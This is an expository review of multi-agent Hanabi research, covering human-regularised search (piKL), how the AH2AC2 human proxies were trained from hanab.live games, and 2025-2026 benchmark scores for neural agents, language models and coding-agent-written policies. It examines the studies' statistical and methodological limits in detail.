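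The reported p-values are 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games. Both match one-sided tests, which count only differences in piKL3's favour. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. Games by the same expert are also not independent, so the evidence that piKL3 is the better partner is at most suggestive. Hu and colleagues could not run enough games to test piKL3's three parts separately, and any one of them might account for the difference.

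Experts in the repeated games scored higher than self-described experts had in single games, by 4.3 points with the ordinary best response and 2.9 with piKL3. The larger gain with the ordinary best response fits Carroll and colleagues' guess that people gain more by adapting to an agent with odd habits. But the two groups of experts may have differed, the repeated-game group had money at stake on every point, and the single-game averages have standard errors above 2.

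Neither experiment included an agent trained without human data. Hu and colleagues left such agents out because they scored only about 16 points with a similar clone, compared with about 23 for their own two agents. The best agents in *Off-Belief Learning* had averaged 16.76 with such a clone, and Other-Play agents 8.55. Liang and colleagues later warned against this comparison because it favours agents that trained with a clone. The ordinary best response dropped from 23.19 points with its clone to 16.73 with the 56 players. Off-belief learning agents might have lost fewer points with the same people, but they weren't tested, so the size of the real gap is unknown.

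### Strength without new conventions

The piKL rule itself limits what $\lambda$ can change. For any two moves $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \frac{\pi_h(a)}{\pi_h(b)}\; e^{(Q(a)-Q(b))/\lambda}.$$

If two conventions work equally well, then $Q(a)=Q(b)$ and the ratio is the same at every $\lambda$, so no value of $\lambda$ produces a player who prefers the less common one.

Lowering $\lambda$ probably makes conventions more uniform. The playouts assume a partner who behaves like the pooled model, so a hint from a minority convention looks like a mistake. Suppose 60% of players use one hint and 40% use another, and the pooled model responds wrongly to the second hint, which loses two points. The rule then gives the second hint a probability of 35% at $\lambda=10$ and 8% at $\lambda=1$. But some very good players may use the minority convention with partners who understand it.

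Jacob and colleagues found support for this in the games they looked through, where search avoided many of the clone's blunders while keeping the same signalling conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a range of $\lambda$ values in the board game Diplomacy and interpreted each value as a type of player. These types range from close to the human clone to close to optimal play, and they too all start from one clone.

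So $\lambda$ varies the strength of play, and only over a narrow range in the distilled Hanabi model. It cannot represent groups of players who interpret the same hint differently, and those groups seem to matter. Experts averaged 23.14 points with one another and 19.29 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap partly to a few well-known sets of conventions that experts recognise in each other's play. BoardGameArena has few such players, so the clone had little chance to learn those conventions. As a next step, Hu and colleagues suggested fitting the human policy to each partner over repeated games.

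Other researchers could not try this with the same materials because, as Dizdarević and colleagues noted in 2025, the human games and test partners from this line of research were not public. Dizdarević's group trained new partners with a similar KL penalty and published 3,079 human games, but kept the partners and the rest of their data private so that nobody could train an agent to exploit them.

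## How the AH2AC2 proxies were built from 147,621 Hanabi games

Dizdarević and colleagues trained the human proxies for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), a public contest in which research groups pair their Hanabi agents with the same four proxies and compare scores. Two proxies play the two-player game and two play the three-player game. The researchers first trained each proxy to imitate human play, then improved it by having it play with itself, with a penalty for departing from the play it had learned from humans.

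### The games

The logs come from hanab.live and contain 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, all between players who followed the H-group conventions. The two-player games averaged 23.09 points and the three-player games 22.94, compared with 15.88 for the BoardGameArena games that Hu and colleagues used in 2022.

Regular players should score well, but in almost 150,000 games some teams must have lost all three lives, which gives a score of zero. The lowest scores in the logs are 1 with two players and 2 with three, so those games were either never collected or later removed. The shortest game has two moves, too few for a game of Hanabi to end, so at least one abandoned game stayed in. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that the 3,079 games the researchers released were further selected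 by score and carry no player identifiers.

The researchers set aside 858 two-player games and 221 three-player games for validation, and the same numbers for the final test. That left 99,380 two-player games (about 6.5 million moves) and 46,083 three-player games (about 2.7 million moves) for training. By comparison, each of the 2019 Overcooked clones learned from about eight games.

### The clone

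The clone is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that updates a running summary after every turn and uses it to choose the next action. One reason it needs this memory is to interpret hints under the H-group conventions. These conventions call a player's oldest unhinted card the "chop", which is normally the card the player discards when they have to discard. A hint that touches the chop may be a warning to keep it, while a hint that misses the chop is an instruction to play a card. If that second kind of hint touches several previously unhinted cards, it refers to the newest of them, so the player has to know which cards had already received hints.

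For training, the researchers split each game into one record per player, each containing only what that player could see. The clone learned to predict the player's action on each turn by minimising cross-entropy loss.

They also shuffled the colours at random in every batch of games, applying the same shuffle to observations and actions. A game in which one player hints "red" and the other plays a red 1 may become one in which the hint is "blue" and the card is a blue 1. With five colours there are 120 possible relabellings, so each game provides many examples. A relabelled game is still realistic as long as people treat all colours alike, and the basic H-group rules don't single out any colour. If some players do have colour habits, such as hinting red first when several hints are equally good, the clone cannot learn them.

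After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, always taking its most probable action. The researchers kept the version with the highest average score. They also tried different settings, such as network size, and kept the two best combinations for each number of players.

Choosing a clone by its self-play score raises the same concern as the hand-picked H_Proxy in Overcooked, because it favours strength over similarity to human players. It may also select against variety, because a clone that switches between hinting conventions will misread some of its copy's hints and so tend to score lower than a clone that uses only one.

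### Why the clones kept losing all their lives

Even the selected clones were fragile, especially with three players. The table compares each clone with the proxy the researchers later made from it. The clone's average over games where it scored above zero is calculated from its overall average and its share of zeros.

| Proxy | Clone's average | Clone's zero-score games | Clone's average in its other games | Proxy's average | Proxy's zero-score games |
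|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player A | 19.6 | 11.42% | 22.1 | 22.55 | 0.10% |
| Two-player B | 19.0 | 17.70% | 23.0 | 22.97 | 0.04% |
| Three-player A | 5.2 | 75.82% | 21.4 | 20.88 | 0.34% |
| Three-player B | 7.3 | 66.02% | 21.5 | 21.21 | 0.20% |

On average, the three-player clones scored zero in about 71% of games, while the finished proxies did so in 0.27%. In the games where they didn't score zero, the clones scored about as well as the proxies. The later training seems to have mainly prevented zero scores and done little for games that were already going well, although the clones' nonzero games may have had easier deals, which would raise their average score.

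A modest difference in error rate is enough to produce such different results. Suppose that a team tries to play 24 cards in a game and that each attempt fails independently with probability $q$. The team scores zero if at least three attempts fail, which has probability

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{24}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{24-k}.$$

This is 12% when $q$ is 0.05 and 72% when $q$ is 0.15, roughly the rates of the two-player and three-player clones.

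The three-player clones had less than half as many games to learn from as the two-player clones, and they matched 51% of the human moves in the test games, compared with 67%. Finesses may also have caused problems, because a clone that mistakes an ordinary hint for a finesse will play a card blind and probably lose a life.

### Self-play with a penalty

The researchers used independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a trial-and-error learning method, to repair the clones. The proxy starts with the clone's weights and plays every seat in the game. A second network, the critic, estimates how many more points the team will score. Training makes an action more probable in a given situation if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse.

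The method is "independent" because each player learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. It is "proximal" because changing an action's probability by more than 20% from its previous value brings no extra gain in the training objective, which guards against sudden collapses in performance. Training ran for five billion timesteps, or about 76 million two-player games if a timestep is one move.

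On its own, this training would reward any convention that scores well in self-play, including ones that no person uses. The researchers therefore minimised a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{IPPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{BC}}\,\|\,\pi^{\text{HP}}_{\theta}\big).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{HP}}_{\theta}$ is the proxy, whose weights $\theta$ change during training, and $\pi^{\text{BC}}$ is the clone, whose weights stay fixed. The IPPO loss falls as the proxy learns to score more. The KL term is

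$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_a \pi^{\text{BC}}(a\mid\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{BC}}(a\mid\tau)}{\pi^{\text{HP}}_{\theta}(a\mid\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is everything the player has seen and done so far. At $\lambda=0$ only the score matters. At $\lambda=1$ the score would have no influence, and the proxy would remain a copy of the clone.

The AH2AC2 penalty averages over the clone's choices, so it is especially large when the proxy neglects an action that the clone often takes. The piKL penalty has the two policies the other way round. If the clone splits 60/40 between two hints and the proxy splits 99/1, the AH2AC2 penalty is 1.18 and the piKL penalty is 0.46. But if the proxy gives a probability of 20% to an action that the clone takes once in a thousand times, the AH2AC2 penalty is only 0.22, compared with 0.88 for piKL. The AH2AC2 penalty is therefore better than piKL's at preserving less common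 human moves, but worse at keeping out moves that people almost never make.

The penalty also keeps the proxy close to the clone's play, and only indirectly to human play. In a position that no logged player reached, the clone's probabilities are partly guesswork, but the penalty still pulls the proxy towards them.

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player proxies. The penalty's weight relative to the score is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.43 for the two-player proxy with $\lambda=0.3$ and 0.11 for the three-player proxy with $\lambda=0.1$, a difference of almost four times.

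### Robustness against likeness

To measure the penalty's effect, the researchers trained a new two-player clone with a smaller network, then trained eight policies from it that differed only in $\lambda$. These policies trained for 20 billion timesteps, four times as long as the proxies. Each then played 5,000 games with itself and predicted the moves in the test games.

| λ | Human moves matched | Cross-entropy loss | Perfect games in 5,000 | Zero-score games in 5,000 |
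|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.385 | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.369 | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.725 | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0.628 | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.548 | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 0.495 | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 0.481 | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.469 | 1,166 | 113 |
| Clone alone | 67.4% | 0.468 | – | – |

The policy trained without a penalty is competent, since it never scored below 13 in these games, but it no longer plays like the people in the logs. When it played with the clone, the team scored far below what either scored with a copy of itself. The policy with $\lambda=0.01$ had the same problem. When $\lambda$ was 0.08 or higher, the clone usually did better with the policy trained with the penalty than with another clone.

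The policy trained without a penalty still matched 32.7% of the human moves, presumably because many moves in Hanabi are obvious under any convention. This is a more useful baseline than zero for judging the other accuracies. The clone matched 67.4%, and the policy trained with $\lambda=0.20$ kept 88% of the clone's advantage over this baseline, while the one trained with $\lambda=0.08$ kept 70%.

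At the other end of the table, a heavy penalty preserves the clone's blunders along with its human habits, and zero-score games return. At $\lambda=0.70$, the policy lost all its lives, and so scored zero, in 2.3% of games. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.20 eliminated these losses but lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Each player makes about 33 moves in a two-player game, so the drop amounts to roughly one more mismatch per player per game.

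This trade may be worse than it looks, because its downside was measured only in positions that people reached, not in the unusual ones that a strange partner can create. Self-play also penalizes cloning errors and real human mistakes alike, because both lose points. A proxy that has stopped losing 71% of its games is more like a person in that respect, but if it has also stopped misreading the hints that people often misread, an agent that gives confusing hints will look better with the proxy than it should.

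The two-player proxies use values of $\lambda$ from the part of the table where accuracy and robustness are both high. The choice for three players has less support, because repeating the ablation there would have taken too much computing time. A light penalty makes sense when the clone is so fragile, but it let the three-player proxies move further from human play. They matched 44% of human moves in the test games, 7 percentage points fewer than their clones, while the two-player proxies matched 63%, 4 points fewer than theirs.

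The distance from the clone also changed with training time. It kept growing under the lighter penalties, but under the heavier ones it rose at first and then shrank. The researchers also trained two policies with the proxies' own settings but without the penalty. Their self-play scores collapsed soon after training began and recovered slowly, and the three-player policy averaged only 3.99 points at the end. The critic starts untrained, so its early estimates are poor, and without the penalty they can destroy skills the clone already had.

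### Playing with the clones

The researchers first paired the proxies with the clones to check that the proxies had kept human conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. The three-player policy trained without the penalty averaged 6.93 with two proxies, so the test can detect a partner with incompatible conventions.

The clone improves about as much as we would expect if its partners were compatible with it and made few mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose the clone makes eight of the 24 plays, each with a 15% chance of failing, and its partners never fail. The chance of losing three lives falls from 72% to about 11%. If the games in which they don't lose three lives average 21 points, the overall average is about 19.

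The proxies evidently respond correctly to the clones' hints. This is only indirect evidence that they would respond correctly to people's hints, because each proxy started as a clone and was penalized during training for differing from it. Anything the clones failed to learn from the logs is missing from both partners in the test. A clone trained on a separate set of games would have been a more independent partner, though it could still share errors caused by the method.

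### Predicting human moves

Action prediction compares the proxies with people more directly. For every move in a test game, the proxy receives the real history up to that point and predicts the player's next move. The two-player proxies ranked the player's move among their two most probable actions 82% of the time and among their top four 95% of the time. The three-player proxies ranked it among their top three 71% to 73% of the time and among their top six 87% to 88% of the time.

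These figures count in the proxies' favour, since in many positions a sensible person could choose any of several moves. But the clones did better than the proxies on this test and still lost most of their three-player games. The test games also come from the same community as the training games, and probably from many of the same players, so the results don't show how well the proxies predict other people's moves.

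The published losses for three players are too low to fit the published accuracies. An action outside the proxy's six most probable has a probability of at most 1/7, so its loss is at least 1.95. The minimum is 1.39 for an action ranked fourth to sixth and 0.69 for one ranked second or third. Weighting these minimums by how often they apply gives losses of at least 0.67 and 0.64 for the two proxies, but the paper reports 0.63 and 0.60. The loss must therefore average over more turns than the accuracy does. It most likely includes the turns on which a player can only wait, where the loss is zero. If so, the loss per real decision is about twice the published figure with two players and three times with three. The published losses can still be used to compare agents in games of the same size, but not across game sizes.

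### Two averages

The researchers also compared two statistics that Canaan and colleagues proposed for Hanabi in 2020. Information per play is the share of a card's two attributes, colour and rank, that the player knows when playing it. Communicativeness is how often a player gives a hint when a token is available. The proxies' figures come from 50,000 self-play games.

| Source | Information per play | Communicativeness |
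|---|---|---|
| Two-player logs | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two-player A | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Two-player B | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Three-player logs | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three-player A | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Three-player B | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The agreement rules out some large differences. A proxy that played only fully identified cards would score 1 for information per play, and one that hoarded hint tokens would have low communicativeness. But neither statistic depends on what players take a hint to mean. A team that plays its newest card after a colour hint can have the same figures as a team that plays its oldest, even though players from the two teams would play very badly together.

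Averages also don't show how much players differ. If half the players hint on 30% of their opportunities and the other half on 64%, their average is 0.47, the same as if everyone hinted 47% of the time. Comparing how much the figures vary from game to game would have been more informative, as would reporting them for the policies trained without a penalty. If those policies also score about 0.44 and 0.47, the test provides little evidence of how closely the proxies resemble human players.

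### One annotated game

The remaining check does look at what hints mean. The researchers went through one game between two-player proxies move by move and judged that 58 of the 66 moves (88%) followed H-group conventions. The proxies gave hints to play cards and to save them, responded to such hints, and corrected misleading ones.

Three of the eight failures came from one misunderstanding. A player's partner had signalled that a blue 3 was ready to play, but the player spent three turns giving hints or discarding instead. Late in the game, a proxy gave a green hint that a convention-following partner would misread. Its partner played a green 1, believing it was a green 3, and lost a life. The researchers counted this play as a success because the partner had interpreted the hint according to the conventions.

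They describe most of the mistakes as human-like because the proxies often confused one convention with another. That is plausible, but they annotated no human games for comparison, so it is unclear whether 88% is high or low for people who use these conventions. They also annotated no game by an agent without human training, which would follow some of the rules by accident when it plays a card it can identify as playable or discards one it can identify as useless. The annotated game was the first in their published sample, which is better than a hand-picked one, but one game is too few to measure a rate, especially when a single misunderstanding can cause several failures.

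### How much variety four proxies can contain

Dizdarević and colleagues argue that relying on H-group conventions does not overly restrict the variety of the proxies' strategies. The conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. Players combine these techniques in different ways and learn more of them as they improve, so the logs contain many styles of play.

This is a convincing description of the logs, but the proxies may not contain the same variety. There are only two proxies for each game size. Both learned from the same pooled games, with no input for a player's skill or identity, and they differ mainly in network design, training settings and $\lambda$. The researchers found that the two scored consistently well with each other and concluded that they had converged on compatible strategies. This compatibility makes the benchmark more stable, but it also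 suggests that the second proxy adds little variety.

Self-play training itself reduces variety. Suppose that 60% of players use convention A and 40% use B, that the clone has learned these proportions, and that a team gains a point when both players use the same convention. If the proxy uses A with probability $p$, two copies of it match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and the training loss is

$$-(1-\lambda)\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]+\lambda\Big[0.6\log\frac{0.6}{p}+0.4\log\frac{0.4}{1-p}\Big].$$

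The value of $p$ that minimises this is 0.66 at $\lambda=0.7$ and 0.95 at $\lambda=0.2$. Real training scales the rewards differently, so the exact figures do not carry over, but lowering $\lambda$ still raises $p$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore helps the proxy coordinate with copies of itself partly by making convention B rarer.

Convention B disappears if the proxy always takes its most probable action, as the clones did in their self-play games. Chirra and colleagues report a self-play average of 23.80 for the two-player proxies, about a point more than the 22.76 in the original paper. One possible reason is a change in how the proxies pick actions from their probabilities.

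The best argument for hidden variety is that the proxies have memory. A proxy can behave differently after different histories, so one network could in principle play as a beginner with some partners and as an expert with others. The researchers also argue that a proxy will take account of a partner's different convention once it has seen an unexpected action. They did not test this, and the proxies had little practice at it in training, because people in the logs mostly shared the H-group conventions and every self-play partner was a copy of the proxy. A simple test would be to pair a proxy with partners that use different conventions and see whether it misreads fewer hints late in the game than early on.

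### No test with people so far

None of these checks involved a person playing with a proxy. The researchers call such play the ultimate validation and suggest comparing people's scores and experiences when they play with proxies and when they play with other people. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published such a test. Chirra and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper is the latest to use the proxies, tested their agents only with bots. They warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

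A test with people could also clarify what kind of partner the proxies imitate. Hu and colleagues observed that many experienced players mostly play with people they know, so they can discuss and refine their strategies after games. If hanab.live regulars do the same, many of the logged games are between established partners, who may trust each other's hints more than strangers would. An agent paired with a stranger would then have a more cautious partner than the proxies.

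Comparing people's experiences would show whether a proxy is a believable teammate. Researchers would also have to test the same agents with both proxies and people to find out whether the proxies rank agents correctly. Outside groups would need the organisers' help for either study, because the proxies are available only through an online service and each registered key allows a single evaluation of 1,000 games.

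## How agents have scored with the AH2AC2 proxies, 2025 to 2026

Dizdarević and colleagues published the first scores with the AH2AC2 proxies in 2025. Chirra and colleagues tested a new kind of agent with the two-player proxies in November 2026. They also paired their agents with a hand-written bot, and some ranked very differently with the bot than with the proxies.

### Rules against overfitting

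According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation* documentation, a team first registers its planned experiment, which the organisers review before issuing two keys. The test key gives unlimited games with partners that make random moves. The evaluation key connects the agent to the real proxies for a single run of 1,000 two-player and 1,000 three-player games. During this run, according to AH2AC2's *Evaluation API Guide*, the server chooses the number of players and the agent's seats, and sends the agent only its own observations and legal moves.

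The organisers host the proxies so that nobody can train an agent as a best response to its own test partner. Carroll and colleagues did this on purpose with their gold standard. The organisers also provide random partners so that teams can debug their code without learning anything about the proxies. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not seem to have released the proxies publicly.

Most of the logs are private for a related reason. With all 147,621 games, a team could build a near copy of the proxies and train its agent with it. Participants may use only the 3,079 public games, made up of 1,000 for each game size plus the two validation sets. This limit depends partly on trust, since Fukushima and Puphal assembled their own corpus of hanab.live games and others could do the same.

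The single run stops a team from trying many versions of an agent and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions and scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best version's score will be only about 0.3 points too high by luck. But the versions may also differ in how well they suit these particular proxies. If those differences shift scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, picking the best of 20 adds about 1.9 points, none of which would carry over to play with people.

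Pre-registration makes it harder to change the description of an experiment after seeing the result. But a team that can register many experiments can still select which results to report.

The organisers also offer an optional action-prediction test on games that they held back from training and keep private so that no agent can memorise the answers.

None of these rules prevents an agent from overfitting to clones in general, so Liang and colleagues' warning about clone-trained agents in Overcooked also applies to agents that train with a clone trained on the public games.

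### The first leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues tested nine agents. The agents in the last two rows of the table depend on the private logs, so they are reference points outside the competition. The loss is cross-entropy in the action-prediction test, where lower is better.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean, two players | Median | Loss | Mean, three players | Median | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
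| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| Best response to a small-data clone | Public | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| Small-data clone improved by self-play | Public | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
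| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Small-data clone | Public | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best response to a full-data clone | All | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |
| The proxies with each other | All | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |

The off-belief learning agent, which used no human data, came first in the two-player game. The organisers had no three-player version of it. A best response to a clone trained on the public games scored 1.63 points less than the off-belief agent. A best response to a clone trained on the full logs scored 3.18 points more than the one based on the public games and almost matched the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot make good use of a small set of human games.

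That seems right for the methods as they ran them, but the agents differed in more than their data. Their small-data best response had no memory, while the off-belief learning agent had one. They also trained three versions of each agent that used the public games and chose which one to test by its loss on recorded human moves, which turns out to be a poor guide to the score. The full-data best response had trained with a clone built from the same logs as the proxies, so its score of 22.59 may overstate how well it would do with people.

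The small-data clone averaged 2.12 points. It lost all its lives in at least half its games, even with a partner that almost never loses all its lives when playing with a copy of itself. Every public two-player game scored at least 13, so the clone had no examples of how people play when a game is going very badly.

Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play had nearly the same mean score in two-player games, but Other-Play's median was 19. The better half of its games therefore averaged at least 19 points, and the worse half averaged at most 8.8. A person playing with it would usually score well but sometimes very badly.

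DeepSeek-R1, a language model that chose each move from a written description of the game, played only 100 games in each condition. Its three-player mean was the highest of the nine agents, by 0.59 points. If its scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, the standard error would be 0.9, so this lead would not show that it was better. Its two-player score rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when it was told the conventions, and this gain is more convincing.

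The three-player scores also partly measure how well an agent plays with a copy of itself. The organisers use every seating that mixes the agent with the proxies, which gives three seatings with one copy of the agent and three with two. If each seating gets the same number of games, half the games include two copies, so an agent with private conventions can still use them in those games.

### Good predictions and poor teamwork

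In both the two-player and three-player games, the small-data clone had the lowest prediction loss but the worst score. The second-best scorer in the two-player game had the second-worst loss. The rank correlation between low loss and high score, which ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), is −0.21 for the seven two-player agents with both measures and −0.14 for the six three-player agents. With so few agents, these values are compatible with no relationship.

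Part of the reason is that cross-entropy heavily penalizes an agent for giving a recorded move almost no probability. A best response learns to play the move that scores highest with its partner and gives the others almost no probability. If it gave a probability of one in a billion to half of the recorded moves and predicted the rest perfectly, its loss would be 10.4, about the same as that of the small-data best response. In many positions, the small-data best response may have chosen another sensible move.

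Counting correct predictions avoids this penalty, but the conflict remains. The small-data clone matched 46% of the two-player moves, and the best response to a small-data clone matched 25%. The best response had learned to score well with a partner who plays roughly like a human, which does not require playing like that partner.

The small-data clone fails for the same reason as other clones. In a real game it has to continue from its own mistakes, while the prediction test contains only positions that people reached.

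### Policies written as programs

DeepSeek-R1 had to reason afresh on every turn. Language models that reason this way can do reasonably well in mixed teams. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of o4-mini agents with one Grok 3 Mini agent scored between all-o4-mini and all-Grok 3 Mini teams. Self-play agents trained separately usually do much worse than this when they play together.

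A language model can also write a program that plays the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in simple games, including a miniature Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe option for players who cannot tell which one their partner uses. The models wrote each program in a single attempt, and the programs coordinated poorly with others written independently.

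Chirra and colleagues returned to the idea with newer models and let them revise their work. They call a language model with tools for editing and running code a coding agent. In each run, it has two hours to produce a Hanabi policy:

1. It receives the rules, a description of what a player can observe and do, and a template for the program. It has no internet access and cannot read the game's source code.
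2. It writes a policy, has copies of it play together, and studies the results. Its instructions are to do well with independently written partners, but it never plays with any.
3. It records why it made each change and whether the change helped, then submits the version it expects to do best with strangers.

The finished program plays without further help from the language model. Chirra and colleagues ran this six times for each model, with differently worded instructions, and repeated the experiment with a description of the first level of the H-group conventions. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in its notes that it had created alternative partners to check whether its policy depended too much on playing with a copy of itself.

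The programs coordinated well across runs but were weaker players than the best neural networks. Fable's programs averaged 20.55 points in self-play, compared with about 24.5 for the strongest networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for working out one's own cards from a long history of hints and plays, which a network can learn to do over billions of moves.

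They therefore built a hybrid. A neural network with memory trains by self-play, and on each turn the training program also checks what the written policy would do after the same history $\tau$. If that action is $a_{\text{code}}$, the network $\pi_\theta$ minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SP}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}}\mid\tau)\big],\qquad \lambda=0.2.$$

The first term falls as the self-play score rises. The second rises as the network gives the written policy's action a lower probability, adding 0.02 to the loss at a probability of 0.9 and 0.92 at 0.01. The network can still depart from the written policy when another action is clearly better.

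This is close to how Dizdarević and colleagues trained their proxies. If the reference policy always picks one action, the KL penalty they used reduces to this second term. The main difference is that the proxies' conventions come from a clone of human games, while the hybrid's come from a program based on a written description, so the hybrid can follow human conventions without training on game logs.

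### Two partners from one community

Chirra and colleagues paired their agents with the two-player AH2AC2 proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote. They set the bot to follow the first level of the H-group conventions, the same level they described to the coding agents. In the table, "Separate runs" is the cross-play score between independently produced versions of the same agent.

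| Agent | Conventions supplied | Self-play | Separate runs | AH2AC2 proxies | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | No | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High-entropy self-play | No | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | No | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | No | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 21.93 | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
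| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 18.59 | 18.26 | 16.92 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 20.00 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 20.05 | 19.09 | 17.75 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
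| Hybrid, Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The second row is evidence against relying on cross-play between training runs. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) added a strong reward for keeping an agent's action probabilities spread out during training. This makes a run less likely to settle at random on one of several equivalent conventions, so separate runs tend to arrive at the same policy. The method does this extremely well, but its agents scored 2 points less with the AH2AC2 proxies than ordinary self-play agents did. That difference could be chance, because the ordinary agents varied so much from run to run.

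Both hybrids scored higher than all the other agents, with the proxies and with the bot. The Astra hybrid also scored more with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself (21.05). Over all 14 rows, the rank correlation between scores with the proxies and scores with the bot is 0.67.

Much of the disagreement comes from level 4 off-belief learning, which ranks third with the proxies and twelfth with the bot. Without this agent, the correlation rises to 0.84, but the agent also led the 2025 leaderboard. Researchers who had only the proxies would reach the opposite conclusion from those who had only the bot about whether it is a good partner for H-group players.

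The effect of supplying the conventions was just as inconsistent. Averaged over the four language models, it raised scores by 7.6 points with the bot but by less than 0.1 with the proxies. Fable gained 5.38 points with the bot and lost 1.17 with the proxies, although the loss is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The lack of benefit with the proxies is odd, because the models were given a description of H-group conventions and the proxies were fitted to the games of H-group players.

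The bot may be less tolerant of unfamiliar play than the proxies are. A hand-written program may draw firm conclusions from each hint, so a partner who uses hints differently leads it into repeated errors. The proxies learned from people, who do not always follow the rules exactly, so they may cope better. One check is how far each agent's score drops from its self-play score. Off-belief learning at level 4 drops by 4.4 points with the proxies and 18.9 with the bot, about 4.3 times as much. Fable without the conventions drops by 1.2 and 5.7 points, a ratio of 4.7. So far, these similar ratios suggest that the same mismatches lower scores more with the bot.

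But Fable with the conventions drops by 3.6 points with the proxies and 1.6 with the bot. Every agent in the table without the supplied conventions loses more with the bot, and every agent with them loses more with the proxies. A difference in strictness alone could not produce this pattern, so the proxies and the bot must also interpret some hints differently.

The bot and the supplied description cover only the first level, while hanab.live players learn further techniques as they improve, some of which change what a hint means. An agent that reads every hint by the first-level rules would therefore misunderstand some hints from more advanced players. The proxies may also have drifted from human play during their own self-play training, which would explain some of the mismatch. The scores alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

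The agents in the rows marked "No" also differed in how much information they had about the conventions. In tests by Chirra and colleagues, four language models earned 83% to 89% of the points for recalling first-level H-group rules and answered 42% to 75% of worked examples correctly. Some of the coding agents' advantage over off-belief learning with the bot may come from this knowledge, since the models had trained on text about human play, though not on the challenge's logs.

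A coding agent's results can also vary widely from run to run. GPT-6 Astra without the conventions had a standard error of 1.61 points over six runs, so the standard deviation of its policies' scores with the proxies was nearly 4 points. The hybrids were much more consistent, with a standard error of about 0.2.

For games of three to five players, Chirra and colleagues report scores with the bot but not with the AH2AC2 proxies. The Astra hybrid's advantage over the Astra program alone shrinks in these games. With three players, the hybrid scored 22.91 and the program 22.72, but with five, the hybrid scored 20.03 and the program 20.91.

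### Why the 2025 and 2026 scores differ

Level 4 off-belief learning scored 21.04 with the two-player proxies in the 2025 paper and 19.70 in the 2026 paper, while the proxies' own average rose by about a point. In both papers, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference.

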